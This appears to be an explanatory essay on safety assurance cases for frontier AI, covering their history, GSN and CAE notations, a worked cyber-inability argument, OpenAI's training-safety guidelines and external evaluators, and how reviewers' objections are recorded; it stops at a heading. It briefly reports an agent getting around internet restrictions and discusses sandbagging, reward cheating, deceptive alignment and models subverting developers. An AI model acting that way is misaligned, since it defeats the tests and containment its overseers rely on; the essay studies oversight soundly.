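# Safety Assurance Cases for AI Systems and the Tracking of Objections in Review

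## What an assurance case is and who reviews one

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases, repeats a definition long familiar in British defence: a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given application and operating environment.

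Suppose a village committee writes an assurance case for opening an old wooden footbridge during a summer fair. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top-level claim is the one the whole document is written to establish. Here it is that the bridge is safe for forty people at a time on the day of the fair. Two smaller claims support it, that the timbers can bear the weight of forty adults and that a steward will keep any more people off. Evidence is what the committee can produce to support these claims, in this case the result of a load test with sandbags and the stewards' rota. Review is the work of reading the case to find out whether it holds. A reviewer may accept both pieces of evidence and still reject the conclusion, because a test with stationary sandbags does not show that the bridge is safe when forty people walk across it in step. Even a sound case for the day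 of the fair does not show that the bridge is safe in January with ice on the planks.

### Why a regulator asks for an argument

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, and regulators of aviation, railways and medical devices have also asked for them. In the early 1990s, researchers at York who were dissatisfied with existing ways of presenting safety arguments developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which an author draws the argument as a diagram of connected boxes. A group of industrial and academic users published a standard for GSN in 2011.

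Many regulators issue checklists instead. Under these prescriptive rules, the operator shows that it followed each step, and everyone assumes that the steps together produce a safe system. That assumption is reasonable where engineers have built the same kind of thing for decades and know how it fails, but it is weak where the system is new, because whoever wrote the list had to foresee the failures. A checklist for footbridges might cover the height of the handrail and the weight-limit sign, and the bridge with the brass band would pass. Safety cases belong to a different tradition, goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator names the outcome and the operator has to explain why this plant, in this place, achieves it. This makes the people who know the system best responsible for foreseeing its failures.

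Those people also want permission to operate, and a well-known problem with the method is that an author who starts from "this aircraft is acceptably safe" can usually find arguments to put under it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, criticised GSN for this in his 2009 review. He said that an author could assume in the top goal what the argument had to show, and that consultants were producing charts yards long that had become an end in themselves. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety".

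Feakins and colleagues report a related complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases for AI have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk from the first design decision onwards, and that his complaint applies more to the version AI researchers have adopted than to the original. This seems a fair description of the method as safety engineers teach it, but it doesn't change the incentive, because the developer still chooses the conclusion first and then argues for it. Much therefore depends on who reviews the case and what they are allowed to see.

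### From nuclear plants to training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argued that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It proposed safety cases as one way to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research topic the same year.

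Early proposals argued that AI developers should use assurance cases because the method had served nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues point out that this follows only if developers adopt the techniques as well as the name. In their view, much of the AI work fails to do so, mainly in its timing. In the older industries, engineers begin the case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, so the argument amounts to saying that the developer tested the model and found nothing bad enough to prevent release. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument.

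OpenAI has since raised the question at an earlier stage, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. The timing looks deliberate, because days earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

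In that post, OpenAI said it would require structured documentation, but it did not make a full safety case a condition of training. It said the documentation would ideally rise to the level of a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment.

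Within that scope, the documentation must cover three layers of protection. The first is alignment training, which includes repairing flawed training tasks so that a model does not earn reward by cheating, and tracking whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The second is containment. Developers harden the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs, have models attack it to find gaps, and store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The third is monitoring, which includes an on-call person who receives priority alerts and a mechanism that pauses the run automatically.

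In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now. But he doubted that all of it together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about "the enumeration pattern". He presumably means the habit of listing known dangers and answering each one, which doesn't protect against dangers missing from the list. If so, a safety case can have the same weakness as a checklist, which is what regulators adopted the method to avoid.

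By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and stated that OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. This partly resembles the through-life approach of the older industries. However, a safety review need not take the form of a safety case, and OpenAI did not equate the two.

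The latest proposal would apply to every developer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a defined capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The thresholds would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. Only the developer would therefore have a reliable perplexity figure for its model, and that figure would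 largely determine when it must demonstrate its safeguards. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Four kinds of people take part in a review: the developer who writes the case, reviewers inside the organisation, reviewers outside it, and the decision-maker. The last two roles are easy to confuse because in nuclear power the regulator fills both. It reviews the operator's case and grants permission only if the case is convincing. In the footbridge example, the roles are separate. An engineer from the next town reports that the sandbag test does not cover people walking in step, and the parish council decides what to do. The council may close the bridge, or open it on condition that the marching band uses the road instead. It may also accept the risk, but that would not make the engineer's objection wrong.

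OpenAI's September guidelines assign each of these jobs to someone. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account by 卜 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the sequence. Once the safety documentation is complete, a second employee looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run alone. The senior leader in charge of the run is personally accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company is to start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs.

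The dissent report is the most interesting part of this for anyone tracking objections, because a named person must object and another team must reply. The three leaders in effect judge whether the reply is good enough, and at least one of them runs the research whose progress is at stake. Mowshowitz would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the power is not confined to a single level of management.

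Other developers have assigned review differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies on the forum LessWrong, lists internal councils at Google DeepMind that review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. At Anthropic, high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside ordinary management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and to a committee of the board. At all three companies, the people who decided were part of the developer's own governance. These arrangements date from 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

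Outside reviewers therefore act as advisers, and their advice is based on what the developer lets them see. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers access based on the needs of each assessment, including to source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and conversations with staff. OpenAI says the work complements its safety cases.

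Apollo's assignment comes closest to the review of a case in the sense used here, because it starts from claims. As quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months on four statements:

- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers;
- strong tests do not bring such behaviour out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
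- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Each could turn out false. Apollo will publish its conclusions along with the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

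Transluce will receive safety case documentation and the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment after training, but may not share results about internal-only models with the public. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is hard to distinguish from a contractor's.

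How far this counts as outside review is in dispute. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessing teams and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's objections rest largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This gap matters more for safety cases than the question of independence, because an argument that relies on a monitor pausing a run gives little assurance if staff have switched the monitor off, and a reviewer who sees only the argument cannot tell whether they have.

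### Structured cases and prose reports

AI developers use the language of safety cases for documents that take different forms. Google DeepMind has published an inability case, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability the harm would require. The case is structured as separate claims that a reviewer can examine one at a time. Anthropic uses continuous prose in the risk reports it publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. In the earlier policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" on the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals, so the word "case" in a policy does not indicate what form the resulting document will take. OpenAI's September post contains guidelines for making a case but no argument about a particular model. According to Bu, the company's completed documentation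 goes to internal oversight bodies and auditors, while the duty to publish applies to the findings of incident investigations.

Objections are easier to track in a structured case than in prose. Suppose the committee has written a structured case and receives the engineer's objection about the brass band. The claim about the timbers has its own label, and the objection is attached to the step from the sandbag test to that claim. In the next version, a reader can look up the same label and see whether the committee ran a new test, lowered the limit to twenty people or left the objection unresolved. If the committee has instead written three pages of prose, it may answer the objection by rewording a paragraph, leaving no record of the original sentence or the objection in the new version. A later reader would then need the earlier draft, or the engineer's account, to learn that anyone had objected.

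A diagram does not guarantee a good argument, and good prose can carry a better argument than a bad chart. In 2007, Habli and Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN, warned that a GSN diagram is only a depiction of a safety case, as Magritte's painting of a pipe is only a picture of one. But labelling each claim lets reviewers record an objection against a specific claim. With a prose report, the record of objections has to come from somewhere else, usually from whatever the reviewer chooses, or is allowed, to publish.

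## How a safety claim is divided into smaller claims and evidence

A reviewer can only object to a claim that is specific enough to be wrong, so the top-level claim of an assurance case should name the system, the setting in which people will use it, the property it should have, the threshold for having that property, and the period for which the claim holds. For example, the village committee's claim that the bridge is safe for forty people at a time on the day of the fair is easier to check than "the bridge is safe" because it gives a number of people and a date.

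Published examples often leave one of these parts vague. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the firm that developed the CAE notation, gives the example claim "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". This specifies the setting but not how safe is "adequately safe". A reader of *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, a LessWrong post about AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, questioned a claim that deployment poses no unacceptable risk "within its 1 year lifetime". The reader asked whether the developer would withdraw or update the system after a year, or had chosen the limit to keep the analysis manageable. If the developer has no plan to withdraw the system, it will still be running after the period its safety case covers.

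Suppose, as an invented example, that a software company wants to give its staff a language model, M, along with a set of tools, T, such as a code editor and a terminal. Its safety team writes this top-level claim:

- C0: Model M, used by the company's staff with tools T, cannot carry out a serious cyber attack on its own.

C0 specifies the system, the setting and the property, but its threshold depends on the undefined word "serious", and it gives no time period. The team adds two notes to fix this. The first defines a serious attack as one that takes control of another organisation's network. Under the second, the claim expires after six months, or as soon as anyone changes M or T. The team sets a time limit because people keep finding better ways to use existing models, so M could become more dangerous in practice without changing.

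### Toulmin and the unstated warrant

Much of the vocabulary for what goes under a top-level claim comes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who published his model of argument in 1958. His work heavily influenced the early development of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

Toulmin distinguished a claim from its grounds, the specific facts offered to support it. He called the general way of reasoning from those facts to the claim the "warrant", and whatever makes the warrant trustworthy its "backing". A qualifier such as "probably" limits the claim, and a rebuttal is a set of circumstances in which the claim would fail.

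In the footbridge case, the grounds are that the timbers held sandbags weighing as much as forty adults. The warrant is that a bridge that holds a stationary load will also hold moving people of the same weight, and the backing might be a table in an engineering manual. The engineer from the next town accepted the grounds but rejected the warrant, which the committee had never written down. A Macmillan writing textbook defines warrants as the assumptions, stated or unstated, that underlie an argument. People often leave them unstated in ordinary argument, but safety engineers try to write them down.

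Safety cases have kept some of Toulmin's parts better than others. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes current practice as using claims, evidence and a warrant that links the two. Rebuttals remain as the objections that reviewers record. The qualifier has largely disappeared, since most diagrams show a claim as either established or not. Authors can instead state the uncertainty in the claim itself. In a summary of their Assurance 2.0 method, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) allow claims that contain a probability, for example that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

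### Five ways to divide a claim

An author who needs to support a claim has a fairly small number of moves. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived a set of standard steps from the structure of real cases. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, list five of these blocks:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. The committee did this when it separated the strength of the timbers from the size of the crowd.
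- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as sandbags in place of people.
- Concretion gives a vague term a more exact meaning, as the company did with "serious".
- Calculation or proof derives a value.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence.

Each block needs a side-claim, which states why the smaller claims or the evidence are enough. It serves the same purpose as Toulmin's warrant. For a decomposition, the side-claim is usually that the parts cover everything that matters. For a substitution, it is that the two things are alike in the ways that matter, which did not hold in the sandbag test. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues admit that they often omit side-claims from an outline to keep it short, though a real case would have to state and justify them.

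Some main claims make sense only if a side-claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), gives the example of a claim containing the fraction x/y, which is meaningless unless y is nonzero. A claim that nobody ever supports becomes an assumption, but the manifesto lets an author leave a side-claim unsupported early in development, on the view that the gap will be a constant reminder that the step is imperfect.

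### An argument about model M

The company cannot let M loose on somebody's network to see what happens, so it argues from tests. Under C0 the team writes two claims, each with its own evidence:

- C1: M succeeds on under 10% of attempts at proxy tasks P, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack.
- E1, the evidence for C1: M made 60 attempts and failed every time.
- C2: Any system able to mount the attack would succeed on at least 10% of attempts at P.
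- E2, the evidence for C2: the judgement of security experts.

C0 follows if C1 and C2 are both true. If M could mount the attack, then by C2 it would succeed on at least 10% of attempts at P. But by C1, its success rate is under 10%, so M cannot mount the attack. This argument holds only if the terms mean the same thing in each claim. "The attack" in C2 must cover every attack that counts as serious under C0, and M must have had tools T during the tests.

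The uncertainty therefore lies lower down, between the claims and their evidence. Sixty failures do not prove that M always fails. If M's true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. With p at 10%, that probability is only about 0.2%. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the team sets (1 − p)^60 equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

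p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

This figure of 4.9% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on M's success rate. If the rate were any higher, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be less than 5%. The bound is about half the 10% limit set by C1.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 60 attempts were five tries at each of twelve tasks, and M either always solves a given task or never does. The team then has only twelve independent results, and the same formula gives an upper bound of 22%, which is too high to establish C1 even though M failed every attempt. A careful team would state the independence assumption in the case, because a reader who sees only "0 out of 60" would have no reason to ask whether the attempts were independent.

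No similar calculation supports C2. C2 covers every system that could mount the attack, including systems nobody has built, so the experts have to reason from what the attack involves. If it requires finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, they may judge that a system with both skills would solve such exercises at least one time in ten. This judgment is plausible, but it is much weaker support than 60 recorded results, and C0 depends on C2 as much as on C1.

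C2 implies that a system which fails at P cannot mount the attack, but not that a system which succeeds at P can. If M had succeeded on 15% of attempts, C1 would be false and the argument would no longer support C0, but C0 might still be true.

In terms of blocks, the step from C1 to C0 is a substitution, and C2 is its side-claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe substitution as converting "something measured" into "something useful". They note that the warrant for such a step may refer to a theory outside the case, and that an industry committee could standardise this theory. A bridge engineer, for example, can cite a published table for how timber behaves under load, but the company has only its experts' opinion of how P relates to a real attack.

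### The same fragment in GSN and in CAE

The company could draw this argument as a diagram in either GSN or CAE, two notations that show slightly different things. *Tool support for assurance case development* (2022), published by NASA, describes such diagrams as a "visual index" into the reasoning and evidence of a safety case.

| Part of the example | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
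| Meaning of "serious", six-month limit | Context attached to C0 | Text inside the claim |
| Step from C1 and C2 to C0 | Strategy (parallelogram): "Argument from failure at proxy tasks" | Argument: substitution of proxy tasks for the attack |
| C1 | Goal under the strategy | Sub-claim |
| C2 | Second goal under the strategy | Side-claim of the substitution |
| E1 | Solution (circle): "Results of 60 attempts at P" | Evidence for C1 |
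| E2 | Solution (circle): "Experts' report on P" | Evidence for C2 |
| The attempts are independent | Assumption (oval marked A) attached to C1 | Side-claim with nothing under it |

GSN also has a justification element, an oval marked J in which an author explains why a goal or strategy is there. An arrow with a solid head means that one element supports another, and an arrow with a hollow head means that an element supplies context. The arrows must not form a loop, so no claim can end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has not yet developed the goal. The team would draw one under C2 while waiting for the experts' report.

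GSN's strength is its treatment of setting and scope. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to its own element. If C0 specifies one version of M, test results from an earlier version conflict with it, and a reviewer can see this without reading the results. GSN also requires a solution, the element that cites evidence, to be a noun phrase because, in SCSC's words, solutions "make no claim". A solution may read "Results of 60 attempts at P" but not "M is harmless", so the team must put what it thinks the results show in a goal, where someone can dispute it.

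CAE has fewer symbols, so an author who wants to define a term or limit the scope does so in the text of the claim, where it is easier to miss. But CAE shows the warrant more clearly, at least when the author uses the blocks. C2 explains why test results bear on C0, and its position as a side-claim shows that it belongs to that step. In GSN, C1 and C2 are two rectangles side by side, and a reader has to work out from the wording that C2 is the reason C1 matters. If the team put C2 in a justification instead, they could not attach the experts' report to it, because GSN permits no supporting arrow from a justification to a solution.

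Neither GSN nor CAE requires an author to state the warrant. A GSN strategy only describes a step in the argument, and deleting it leaves the claims unchanged. Adelard says the argument element of CAE is also optional, and permits a direct link when the approach is straightforward or familiar to the audience. Assurance 2.0 is stricter. In Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, every step in the argument has a parent claim, one or more sub-claims and usually a side-claim.

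There is also some doubt about what the arrows mean. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) argues that the meaning of GSN remains largely informal, so experts have to judge whether a goal needs all of its sub-goals or only one, and how to combine several uncertain supports. The 2021 standard partly resolves this by treating a goal as true if all its sub-goals are true, and by requiring both lines of argument where an author gives two. But this leaves no obvious way to show that the second line is a backup in case the first fails.

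The core notation doesn't deal with uncertainty either, so someone has to work out separately how sure the team can be of several claims together. If the team is 90% sure of C1 and 80% sure of C2, it can be anywhere from 70% to 80% sure that both are true, depending on how the two doubts are related.

### The published cyber inability template

The invented case is a simplified version of the argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used CAE because they expected readers new to these diagrams to find it easier than GSN. Their template shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They chose not to set a numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate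 a frontier model against one.

The argument first divides overall risk into domains such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. This decomposition depends on a demanding side-claim that the developer has found every major domain and that the individually acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. The argument then divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which do not. This second split is complete by definition, but only because "novel" includes attacks nobody has thought of, which a developer cannot test a model for.

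For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that, even with the system's help, this person cannot find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a concern in the others. This assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the system, which may not be true.

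The template's proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the model can discover flaws, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. A side-claim states that a system which scores below the threshold on either set is of no concern under this risk model. C2 is the equivalent claim in the invented example, but the template divides its side-claim into two smaller claims. The first is that the exercises resemble the real activity closely enough, or otherwise predict success at it. The second is that the threshold corresponds to a real difference in skill. The best way to set the threshold is to measure how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search to help them. The company's figure of 10% is not based on such measurements.

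The developer then chooses evaluation settings, which can be automated tests, tests in which a person gives the model hints, or experiments that measure how much better people do with the model. Goemans and colleagues want both automated tests and experiments with people, because an attacker with some technical skill could build the model into an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

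Results appear only at the bottom of the diagram, and even they need an additional claim that the evaluators drew out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires. The evaluators could fall short because of poor prompting or a lack of tools, or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The invented case has no equivalent claim, though its 60 failures would mean little if the team had used the same poorly written prompt every time.

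The template has eight levels where the company's case has three, and much of the extra depth consists of arguments for warrants. These arguments have to stop somewhere, and Goemans and colleagues leave three of their side-claims as assumptions. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is harmless because it cannot be false. The other two could be false. One is that a proxy needs only suitable tasks and a suitable threshold to be adequate. The other is that poor technique and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model.

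Goemans and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their template treats every claim as true or false, and they suggest that future versions should attach probabilities, which would in effect restore Toulmin's qualifier. They say that perhaps the central difficulty for frontier AI safety cases is uncertainty about completeness, such as whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models. The template also concerns help that a model gives to human attackers, while C0 concerns attacks that M carries out on its own, a possibility they still called speculative in 2024.

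### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that begin only when a model is finished, and also to what AI researchers put in them. In the older industries, the argument starts from a risk assessment. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, remove the hazards they can and reduce the rest. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the safety case explains and defends these decisions. Most of the AI safety case sketches start instead from a dangerous capability and a test for it.

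Feakins and colleagues illustrate the alternative with their own GSN argument. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The next level covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for controlling each event covers development, deployment and the time after deployment.

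If the company followed this pattern, it would start from the hazard that M attacks a network while staff are using it. The case might then record that engineers removed attack code from the training data and excluded from T any tool that reaches outside networks, and that somebody reads the logs. None of this appears under C0 now, so the argument there would be the same whether the company had made M harmless on purpose or by accident.

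It is reasonable to reply that the sketches were never offered as complete safety cases. Goemans and colleagues restrict their template to decisions about deployment, call it a proof of concept, and state that a comprehensive case covering a frontier model's whole life "does not seem feasible today". *Safety cases for frontier AI* contains a similar sketch and states that it makes no claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said of the template that a full safety case would also include arguments about an organisation's safety culture and staff training. AISI's definition of a safety case covers a system's training as well as its deployment.

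This answers the criticism that AI researchers have mistaken part of the method for the whole, but a developer in a hurry may still fill in the template and stop there.

They could also reply that an aircraft engine is dangerous unless engineers make it safe, whereas a weak model is incapable of a serious attack even if the developer does nothing to prevent one. On this view, the model's training history adds little to a good test. But this reply becomes weaker as models improve. Once a model could mount the attack unless something stopped it, C1 is likely to fail, and the developer has to argue from safeguards, where design decisions are the main evidence. Training records can help even before then. If engineers did remove attack code from the data, the company has a reason to believe M's low score that does not depend on M having tried its best.

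Feakins and colleagues make a narrower complaint about notation, that the template rests its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyber attacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This complaint is weak as a point about the rules, because Adelard permits such links in CAE and GSN lets a goal rest directly on a solution. The lowest goals in Feakins and colleagues' own diagram also do so.

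The objection that the warrant is missing is a good one for this particular claim. The evidence is that the developer will watch for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the system offline quickly in an emergency. The missing warrant would have to be that a developer who does all this will keep the risk from novel attacks acceptable. That looks doubtful once it is written down. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could come faster than anyone monitoring could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A reviewer who agrees with them can dispute the claim or the evidence, but the diagram omits the warrant, which is the part most open to attack.

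## How an objection is written into the argument

A reviewer who says only "I am not convinced" by a safety case tells its author little about how to respond. The reviewer may think that a claim is false, that it could be true but the evidence does not show it, or that someone recorded the evidence wrongly. Each objection needs a different response, so designers of assurance case notations try to record what kind of objection a reviewer has made and which part of the argument it concerns.

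### Rebutting, undercutting and faulty evidence

The main distinction between kinds of objection comes from the American philosopher John Pollock, who studied defeasible reasoning, meaning reasoning that is good enough to rely on but that new information can overturn. If a wall looks red, a visitor has a reason to believe it is red. If the painter then says the wall is white, that is a rebutting objection, a reason to think the conclusion is false. If the visitor instead notices a red lamp shining on the wall, the wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer supports that conclusion, because a white wall would look red in that light too. Pollock called this second kind of objection an undercutting defeater, and "defeater" is now the technical word for any recorded reason to doubt part of a safety case.

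Some safety engineers add a third kind of objection, to the evidence itself. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses "undermining" for a reason to think that evidence is unreliable and "undercutting" for a flaw in the inference drawn from it. In the footbridge case, a report that a beam cracked under thirty people last summer would rebut the claim that the timbers can bear forty. The engineer's point about people walking in step undercuts the move from the sandbag test to that claim. Evidence that the scales used to weigh the sandbags were broken would undermine the test result. The committee could fix that problem by weighing the sandbags again on working scales, but repeating the test would not answer the point about walking in step.

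Authors do not use these words consistently. The *Assurance 2.0* manifesto has only two kinds, and counts both a test that was too short and a test of the wrong thing as undercutting. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* defines an undercutting defeater as a reason for doubting a claim, which could cover almost any objection. Pollock's narrower sense is more useful to an author because it identifies the step that needs repair. The manifesto does offer a good way to find such steps, which is to ask how likely the evidence would have been if the claim were false. Evidence that would have been just as likely does not support the claim, however much of it there is.

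### Three objections to the case for model M

In the invented case, the claim that model M cannot carry out a serious cyber attack on its own (C0) rests on C1, that M succeeds on under 10% of attempts at proxy tasks P, and on C2, that any system able to mount the attack would succeed on at least 10%. The evidence for C1 (E1) is that M failed all 60 attempts. Suppose that a reviewer now reads the case, and that she and the safety team write the following:

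- D1, an objection to the step from E1 to C1: the testers used weak supporting software. The program that passed M's commands to the test machine cut off long results, so M often could not see what its commands had done.
- R1, the team's reply to D1: in a rerun with better software, M succeeded once in 60 attempts.
- D2, an objection to R1: the rerun used an earlier version of the model.
- D3, an objection to C2: two human experts who are able to mount such an attack scored under 10% on P.

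D1 is an undercutting objection because it removes the reason for believing C1 without showing that C1 is false. The reviewer argues that a capable model might also have failed 60 times if it could not see its results, but does not claim that M would have succeeded with better software.

In R1, the team accepts that the software was weak and offers new evidence. To find the upper bound on M's success rate, it asks which rate p would give one success or none in 60 attempts with a probability of 5%:

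(1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.077

The bound has risen from 4.9% to about 7.7%, still under the 10% that C1 allows. As before, this assumes the attempts are independent.

D2 undercuts the step from the rerun to C1 because the result, though it may be accurate, concerns another model. The manifesto gives a closely parallel example, in which engineers rely on a test oracle, the means of judging whether a system has passed a test. They validated it extensively, but against the previous version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby first call this fairly strong evidence, then ask whether the requirements have changed since that version. If the answer is "yes, a little", the evidence provides no information about the changed requirements, and they give it no value without further information.

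That seems too harsh for D2, because two versions of a language model usually have much in common. But new versions also tend to be more capable, so a test of the earlier one is likely to underestimate what M can do, and underestimates are the errors that matter here.

D3 is a rebutting objection. C2 covers any system able to mount the attack, so a single counterexample makes it false. The team might reply that C2 concerns AI systems, not people. It would then have to explain why its experts could infer a machine's score from the skills the attack requires, when people with those skills score so low.

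Whether an objection rebuts or undercuts depends on which part of the argument the reviewer is considering. D3 rebuts C2, but C2 is the warrant for inferring C0 from C1, so D3 also undercuts that inference.

### Challenge arrows in GSN

Version 3 of the GSN standard, published in 2021, added symbols for objections. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides from the group that maintains the standard, connects this "dialectic" notation with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. The group wanted authors to be able to record counter-arguments and counter-evidence inside the diagram, along with how they had dealt with them.

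The extension reuses the existing boxes. A reviewer writes the objection as a goal, or cites counter-evidence as a solution, and draws a dashed line with an open arrowhead to whatever she is challenging. She can challenge any element of the diagram or any arrow between two elements. A large cross over the challenged element or arrow means that the challenge has succeeded. If there is no cross, the challenge is unresolved.

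*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extension covers both rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Where the dashed line ends usually shows which kind a reviewer means. D3 would point to the goal C2. D1 would point to the arrow between C1 and E1, because the reviewer accepts that M failed 60 times and disputes only what follows from it.

A challenge can itself be challenged. *Dialectic Extension*, a guide to producing GSN diagrams from text files, reproduces an example from the standard in which a counter-argument challenges a goal. In a later version of the diagram, new evidence challenges the dashed line between the counter-argument and the goal, and the cross is drawn on that line. R1 fits this pattern because the team denies that the software's weakness is a reason to doubt C1. It does not dispute that the software was weak, so R1 challenges the line rather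 than the box containing D1.

### Eliminative argumentation

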